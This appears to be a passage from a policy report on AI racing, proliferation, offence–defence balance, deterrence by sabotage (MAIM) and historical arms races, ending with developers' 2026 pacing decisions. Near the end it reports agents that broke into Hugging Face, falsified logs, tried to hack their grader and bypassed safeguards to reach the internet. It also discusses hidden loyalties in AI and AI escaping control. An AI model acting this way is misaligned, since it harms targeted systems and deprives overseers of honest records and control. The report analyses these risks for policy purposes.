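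Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably cooperate to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If one person in a thousand were willing to do this, a group of five would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 500 would have about a 39 percent chance.

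Bostrom considers it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true. The remedies he examines are drastic and include surveillance intense enough to stop a crime before anyone commits it. He acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse such a system.

### What an agreement among the leaders leaves out

In the models of pacing, restraint lasts because each developer expects its rivals to notice cheating and respond. With 500 actors, nobody could monitor all of them. The threat to resume racing would not deter an actor who wanted a disaster, and carrying it out would punish the many who had complied along with the one who had not.

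It also wouldn't help much if only the leaders became safe. If five of the 500 independent actors cut their risk to zero, the chance of at least one disaster would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to benign users.

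Agreements among the leaders can still delay when a capability first appears. If the leaders stop, followers may slow down too, because they depend partly on the leaders' ideas, as in Gan's example of a pause, and because distillation requires a stronger model to copy. But developers a few months behind could also use a pause to catch up, and any of them could then release its model's weights. An agreement that ignores these developers delays the capability but doesn't determine what happens after the delay.

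### The case for spreading capabilities

The main danger of keeping capabilities in a few hands is that somebody will use them to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people who seized states in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems could do their work without refusing. A head of state could deploy systems loyal only to him, a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government later relies on, or a small group could keep the best tools for hacking, strategy and weapons design to itself.

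Private companies already hold much of this power. Segal notes that they could cut weaker states off from computing power, data or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, argues that a single organisation in control of advanced AI could lock in its values permanently, attract ruthless people to its top positions and miss flaws that a wider community would find. The post acknowledges the dangers of proliferation but says they are better studied than those of concentration.

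These arguments support having several capable actors more clearly than having thousands. Suppose each independent institution with comparable AI has an even chance of noticing and stopping an attempted coup. Five institutions would stop it about 97 percent of the time. Another 495 could raise that by only about three percentage points, while the chance that one of them causes a disaster would keep growing. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and sharing capabilities among multiple independent institutions, which does not require giving everyone the weights. Releasing the weights may also redistribute less power than it seems to, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies.

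Another argument for wide access is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight GLM model to defend itself, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. American developers limit their most capable hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that developers cannot anticipate who will be attacked next when they draw up such a list.

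The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Wide access to these systems helps only defenders who have the staff and time to use them.

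Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should rely more on resilience than on keeping AI from spreading. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so fraud is better stopped in the email system. They add that restricting access to a few trusted actors would create single points of failure and be hard to enforce as costs fall. They expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adjust, as they did to earlier general technologies. But slow adoption by everyone else would not help if a small group could do irreversible harm with the first widely available version.

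In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Examples are cleaner indoor air to protect against epidemics and software that can be proven secure. Although he advocates decentralisation, in a January 2025 follow-up he also considered a central emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to gain time to prepare.

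*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Society can discourage harmful uses, stop them from doing damage, or limit the damage afterwards. Against ransomware, for example, it can prosecute gangs, repair software and keep backups. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controlling which systems developers build and release, because that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

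The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models sets a rough deadline for adaptation. AISI calls this lag preparation time, during which defenders with access to the closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A software company may be able to repair its products within 4 to 7 months, but replacing old equipment in hospitals or power stations can take years.

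### Whether attack or defence gains more

Both sides of this argument assume something about the offence–defence balance, which is how easily attackers succeed against defenders with similar resources. In the example with 500 independent actors, a defence that stopped 90 percent of disasters would lower the total risk from 99.3 to 39 percent. One that stopped 99 percent would lower it to 4.9 percent, the same as for five actors with no such defence.

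In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws. A defender can repair the flaws it finds, so an attacker can use only flaws that it has found and the defender has missed.

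To illustrate, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each party independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The table shows how many flaws remain usable on average.

| Chance that each party finds a flaw | One attacker, one defender | Ten attackers, one defender | Ten attackers, ten defenders who share repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 59 | 23 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | Almost none |

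As tools improve, they first help a single attacker and then help the defender. Spreading weak tools to ten attackers makes matters much worse, but when the tools are strong, the number of attackers hardly matters. Defenders who share repairs do far better than one working alone, which supports giving many defenders access to the tools. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so leaving nine flaws unrepaired could be as bad as leaving 50.

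The evidence from hacking so far is mixed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it was less clear whether the model was ahead of the trend in discovering flaws. This difference favours attackers, because a defender can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it. But the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* also reported a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos, a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale, and defenders can start repairing flaws once they are disclosed.

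Laboratory tests provide little evidence of how a model would perform against a prepared opponent. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. Results for software also may not apply to biology, where turning a design into a weapon takes practical skill, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.

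A software flaw stays usable until people install the fix, and each day of delay is more dangerous when many actors have cheap models that can write exploits. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could use them to locate the flaws. The calculation above leaves out this delay because it assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as a defender finds it.

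## Whether several rival powers can be stable, and what past arms races show

Strong states that fear each other's AI systems can watch, bargain with and threaten one another, which is hardly possible with hundreds of small groups that have downloaded a model. People asked whether such rivalries can stay peaceful long before AI. Scholars of international relations call the number of great powers polarity, and they have disagreed since the 1960s about which number is safest.

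### One great power, two or several

Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union each knew where the main threat lay, so neither could overlook a move by the other or leave somebody else to deal with it. Where there are several great powers, each may misjudge who its enemy is or hope that another will stop an aggressor. But the clarity of having one main rival also leads each side to treat almost every move as a threat. Waltz later wrote that two powers tend to overreact while several tend to miscalculate, and he considered miscalculation the greater danger.

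Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. If *n* powers each divide their attention equally among the others, any one rival gets a share of 1/(*n* − 1). That is all of it with two powers, a quarter with five, and a tenth with eleven. A quarrel needs a certain amount of attention to grow into a war, so fewer quarrels should escalate when there are more powers. The number of pairs also rises, from 1 with two powers to 10 with five and 55 with eleven, and two states that clash on one issue are more likely to need each other on another. Arms races should slow too, because each rival sees only part of a state's build-up as aimed at itself. Deutsch and Singer expected these benefits to weaken in the long run.

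Others think one dominant power keeps the peace. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), described a leading state that sets and enforces the rules until its rivals grow faster and the order breaks down, usually in a major war. This theory supports efforts to keep a lead in AI, but it also implies that the danger is greatest when the lead is shrinking. Dominance also doesn't prevent smaller wars. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the time the country had spent at war.

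Statistical tests have not settled the argument. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how concentrated military, industrial and human resources were among the major powers with how much war those powers fought between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield found in 1992 that wars among major powers were most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. If he is right, a move from many equal powers towards a single dominant one first raises the risk of war and then lowers it. The claim that two powers are stable is especially hard to test, because these data contain only one clearly bipolar period, which began in 1945, and nuclear weapons could explain its peace just as well as bipolarity could.

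### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis studied why states fear each other rather than how many there are. His *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how steps one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all of them may end up worse off even though none wanted to attack. Jervis illustrated this with the trust dilemma.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more than a dollar or less to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer affects how fast states arm. He also asked whether, given the forces both sides have, it is better to strike first or to wait, which affects how states behave in a crisis.

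It also matters whether a state can tell its rival's defensive arms from offensive ones. If states can tell them apart, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anybody, and a build-up of offensive arms gives warning of an attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | The most dangerous: states must arm fast and can't show peaceful intentions | States alarm each other, but each can be safe without outdoing the rest |
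| **Arms are easy to tell apart** | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but aggression may pay | The safest: peaceful states can defend themselves without threatening others |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but checking a general-purpose AI model for military uses might reveal how the armed forces plan to use it.

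Vaynman and Volpe would therefore regulate how weapons use AI rather than AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that requires military systems to have distinct hardware or safety protocols, so that others can recognise them. Companies might join to win government customers and stay in lucrative markets. This could make it easier to tell an armed drone from a delivery drone, but it would do less about a race to train the most capable general model, since the same training run can serve both military and civilian purposes.

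Opinions differ widely on whether AI favours attackers. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, guesses that it would favour defence on the battlefield, because better surveillance and aim do most harm to whoever has to cross open ground. Hacking might also discourage attacks, since a general who suspects the enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complex operation. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, fear that superintelligence could let its owner disarm everybody else. Fearon's view would put AI in the top right of the table, where states alarm each other but can safely react slowly, while Hendrycks and colleagues' view would put it in the top left.

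Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the danger of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states can count planes and missiles but have only imprecise tests of AI ability. Two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had already crippled its defences.

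Some precautions avoid the dilemma. Spare data centres and better methods of tracing hackers protect a country's AI industry without giving the country much power to attack, as Karl Mueller argues in his essay. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend is this kind of precaution, but their plans to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces may not be, because a rival could mistake them for preparations to attack.

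### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states that feared a rival's superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. This threat would give every state a reason to hold back. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may even be the default, since a government could turn to sabotage if it feared either a rival's dominance or a rival's loss of control of its AI.

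Each side would have to detect whether the other was attempting an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. They would watch chips, data centres and leading scientists, at first mostly by spying and later perhaps through agreed inspections.

The threat would follow an escalation ladder. A state could start by secretly tampering with a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally strike the building with missiles. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a general war.

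States would also have to leave ordinary AI services alone, tolerate some spying, and refrain from making their most ambitious projects impossible to sabotage. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this arrangement with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, and with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly surveillance aircraft over each other's territory.

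A simple calculation shows why vulnerability matters. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it, at a cost of *D*. Sabotage would stop the project with probability *t* but start a war, at a cost of *W*, with probability *w*. The state gains from sabotage if

*qtD* > *wW*.

Suppose war and domination are equally bad, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working (*t*) and a 20 percent chance of starting a war (*w*). The state should then attack if the chance that its rival will otherwise dominate (*q*) is above 40 percent. If the rival moves its computers underground and *t* falls to 20 percent, the state never gains by attacking, however high *q* is. A covert cyberattack with the same 20 percent chance of working but only a 2 percent risk of war would still be worthwhile if *q* were above 10 percent. The lower risk of war is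 a reason to begin with small steps, and to worry about any defence that makes them useless.

### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the proposal with the conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it, whereas AI advances gradually, so a state could move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering its successors without human help would clearly cross a line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

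The reply about ambiguity is persuasive for a sudden act such as shutting down a power grid, but less so for research that a company automates gradually, because the last human researcher's departure may change little that an outsider can see. One critic also warns that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put it at months to years.

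Rival projects can also be hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm, and calls for tracking algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Spies also have more to watch if development spreads across many sites. The article was a guest contribution to a publication that Hendrycks himself edits.

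Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of these bids but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about 32 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also note that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. This answers the objection that MAIM creates this danger, but MAIM could still fail to remove it, because a frightened government might attack before the inspections existed.

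The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might then ignore its threat. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still help by making a state determined to race spend money on protection or choose safer methods, and that a state refusing all demands for openness would reveal its intentions.

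Better security could undo this arrangement. If projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. In the calculation above, that removes the options with a low risk of war and leaves the one with the highest. MAIM therefore needs states to secure their models against theft while leaving them open to sabotage, and that standard would be hard to agree on and even harder to inspect.

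Past sabotage gives mixed evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, delayed Iran's enrichment without ending it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had helped turn a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme. None of these countries could threaten the attacker's nuclear programme in return. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

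### Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

MAIM starts from the premise that a state with superintelligence could dominate even a nuclear power. Fearon thinks this unlikely, because the state would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't block other ways of delivering a bomb, such as smuggling it into a city. Russia's worries about American missile defence have already contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences can't stop.

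North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decide the result, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. In such an auction, the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If nuclear weapons still protect weaker states in this way once superintelligence exists, *D* in the calculation is smaller, and there is less reason to race or to sabotage.

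Governments may not believe Fearon, however. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can actually do, and he advises the leading country not to oversell its military potential. Rendall and colleagues expect that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, so while his argument weakens the case for fearing a rival's success, it doesn't address the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI.

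### A third power and a fourth

With two powers, each has one rival to watch. With four, each has three, which makes twelve pairs of observer and target. Suppose each observer has a 5 percent chance per year of mistakenly attacking a given rival's harmless project. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 10 percent with two powers and 46 percent with four.

Extra observers also make a real bid for dominance harder to hide. If each rival independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing it, a lone rival misses it 40 percent of the time, but three all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. Even if the rivals notice, each may wait for another to risk war, as Waltz feared. If one does act secretly, the victim has three suspects and may retaliate against the wrong one. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require knowing who carried out an attack, but preventing a wider war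 might require it.

The additional powers may also have less to lose, since a state with hardly any AI industry has little that others could sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. Because MAIM lets any rival disable a project it finds threatening, the most fearful power with the means to attack would set the limit for all. Even if the United States and China agreed that a joint project was safe, Russia could still attack it.

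Neither side of the old debate over whether two powers or several are more stable gives much reason for reassurance here. Deutsch and Singer thought several powers would be calmer because each would watch any one rival less closely, but deterrence by sabotage requires close and constant watching. Two powers, the arrangement Waltz favored, would watch each other that closely but would also tend to overreact.

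### From battleships to the bomb

Researchers have also studied how often arms races end in war. Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl used a different measure in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes after mutual build-ups led to war. The results differ partly because Wallace counted many pairs of states from the two world wars separately. Susan Sample later found a link between arms races and war mainly in the period before nuclear weapons.

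The naval race between Britain and Germany is the best-known case. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet large enough to make Britain reluctant to fight. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made existing battleships, including Britain's own, almost obsolete. This gave Germany a chance to catch up, and in 1908 it began building four large warships a year. In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to order four or six, and under public pressure ordered eight.

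This race ended without a treaty. Talks failed in 1912, and Britain announced that it would keep a 60 percent lead and build two ships for every one that Germany added to its plans. Germany also faced France and Russia on land, so it prioritized its army and in practice accepted the British lead. In August 1914 Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had about 17. Each side's building had made the other build more, which is the condition for a cascade, but the cost of keeping up outweighed the pressure to respond, as in the stable version of Richardson's equations. War still broke out, though not directly because of the naval race, which had helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

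A fuller cascade took place in South America, where Argentina and Chile had agreed in 1902 to limit their navies. Brazil, which was not part of the agreement, ordered dreadnoughts from British shipyards in 1907. The agreement then broke down, as Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910 and Chile ordered two in 1911. Each country saw its neighbour's ships as a threat, and foreign yards would sell the strongest weapon of the day to anyone who could pay, so only money slowed the race.

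Nuclear weapons spread much less than many people expected. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

One chain of nuclear proliferation did form, with China testing a bomb in 1964, India in 1974, and Pakistan in May 1998, 17 days after India resumed testing. But a rival's bomb was only part of the cause, since Pakistan had begun its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and before India's first test. William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova (2008) found little support for forecasts of nuclear chain reactions. Nicholas Miller, in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), argued that the danger was real but that the forecasts helped prevent it. After China's test, the United States took non-proliferation more seriously,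 and it later pressed allies such as Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes.

When a state acquired nuclear weapons, its rivals had a reason to want their own. This usually did not start a cascade because the United States promised to defend its allies, which made it less risky for them to stay unarmed. Making enriched uranium or plutonium also took years and large plants, so other states had time to notice and apply pressure. Japan and South Korea still have no nuclear weapons 20 years after North Korea's first test. A comparable guarantee in AI would have to give states that showed restraint both protection from those that did not and a share of the technology's benefits.

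Scholars also disagree about whether it was good that nuclear weapons spread slowly. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that more nuclear states may be better, because a few deliverable bombs are enough to deter an attack and make any government careful. Scott Sagan replied that the weapons are run by armed forces rather than by perfectly rational governments, and that officers may favour preventive war, fail to protect their arsenals, or cause accidents by following routines. The 1999 Kargil war gave both men some support, because India and Pakistan fought only a year after their nuclear tests but kept the war limited. Sagan's objection is more troubling for AI, because deterring an enemy does not prevent an organisation's own mistakes.

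### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, so nobody could gain a sudden lead by cheating. The treaty only partly restrained the powers, which competed in cruisers instead. When Japan decided that equality mattered more than the money the treaty saved, the others had no way to keep it in.

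The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. Cheating was easy to hide, so fear of the other side's response could not restrain it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for on-site inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. It collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

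The end of a treaty has not always set off a new arms race. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War contributed a great deal to this fall by removing much of the reason to respond to the other side's weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, when relations were far worse. The biological weapons agreement is probably the closest warning for AI, because laboratories and data centres both look much the same from outside, whatever goes on in them.

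### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments ran the nuclear programmes of the Cold War and could order them to slow down, whereas private companies lead AI development in the United States. Mueller notes that the size and variety of this industry make it hard to cripple, but that the government has limited influence over firms that don't want to pay for protection. Companies looking for investors also have a strong reason to exaggerate what AI will do, and a foreign government may mistake the exaggeration for a military plan.

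AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A state that steals a bomb design still has to produce the nuclear material, whereas a stolen model can run as soon as the thief has enough suitable chips. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft would make a monopoly harder to keep, and it would remove the long delay that gave diplomats time to stop nuclear programmes.

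Nuclear tests are hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days in 1949, and seismometers can detect underground explosions from far away. AI companies test their systems on their own computers, which leaves no comparable trace of the results for outsiders to detect.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. Waltz's case for deterrence depends on this, because a state can keep its weapons for decades as a threat and never use them. An AI system might act without orders, so having one could be dangerous even if no government decided to attack. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive lead could replace the anarchy between nations with a hierarchy, and that an AI system that escaped control might end up at the top. A balance among several powers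 offers no protection against losing control of an AI system, since each extra project is another chance for it to happen. That risk does give the rivals a shared interest that Britain and Germany lacked in 1909, because neither had reason to fear its own battleships.

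## Where developers and governments stood in 2026

Rival developers share an interest in not losing control of an AI system, and in 2026 several of them said so publicly. In the models of AI racing, whether this shared interest leads to restraint depends on how many developers are near the front, how dangerous they think the technology is, what they expect of each other and how much the winner gains. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on the first three factors but very little on how much the winner gains.

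### How many leaders, and how far apart

Within nine hours of Dario Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The other leaders who spoke up were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Meta, a fifth American company near the frontier, let METR examine its internal models earlier in the year.

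*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in this claim, because a short lead makes his company's delays look more damaging. But open-weight models trail by four months on Epoch AI's index, which suggests, if anything, a smaller gap.

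New models arrive so often that a lead of a few months is hard to see in the products on sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so product rankings may not show which developer is ahead.

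The danger of such a close race depends largely on whether the winner takes everything. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, favour an industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a single winner. The industry may not develop as they want.

### What the summer's incidents changed

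In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation.

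In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The second is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement).

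Amodei also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so developers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He argues that even one or two extra years now would greatly reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he has raised his estimate of the hazard, and he also expects safety researchers to make better use of the time than they could have in 2023.

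The incidents are a rough test of Tan's prediction that a survivable accident would not slow the race unless governments changed the payoffs. Developers reacted before any government changed the rules, pausing some training and asking for regulation. But by early December, Congress had passed no new law and models were still growing more powerful, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The test is also poor because AI's growing role in its own development could have alarmed the companies without any accident.

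According to Ya Libnan, a large number of OpenAI and Anthropic staff think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and some want to stop training new ones. President Trump is far less worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Developers and governments may therefore be making decisions based on very different views of the hazards.

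### Restraint taken alone

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a decision it says came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman complain that they increasingly have to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier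 models until it could detect misuse better.

If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a complete six-week stop would use up half that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the company continued smaller-scale research. The staff moves could matter more, because faster safety research would make pacing easier to sustain.

Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the company to resume. The best evidence that the delay is real may be the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month.

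The post also casts doubt on how large a sacrifice the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, and releases continued through the autumn. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

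A delay that nobody can verify does little to reassure rivals. Embedded evaluators could provide more reassurance, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will join. If each of the other four leading American companies had an independent 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all four would join would be 41 percent. If three Chinese developers with the same odds also had to join, the chance would fall to 21 percent.

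Those figures would be too pessimistic if companies became more willing to join as others did. They also apply to a pledge that takes effect only if every company joins. A company that pledged to slow down once its two closest competitors did would be much more likely to have to keep its word, though it would risk losing ground to the rest.

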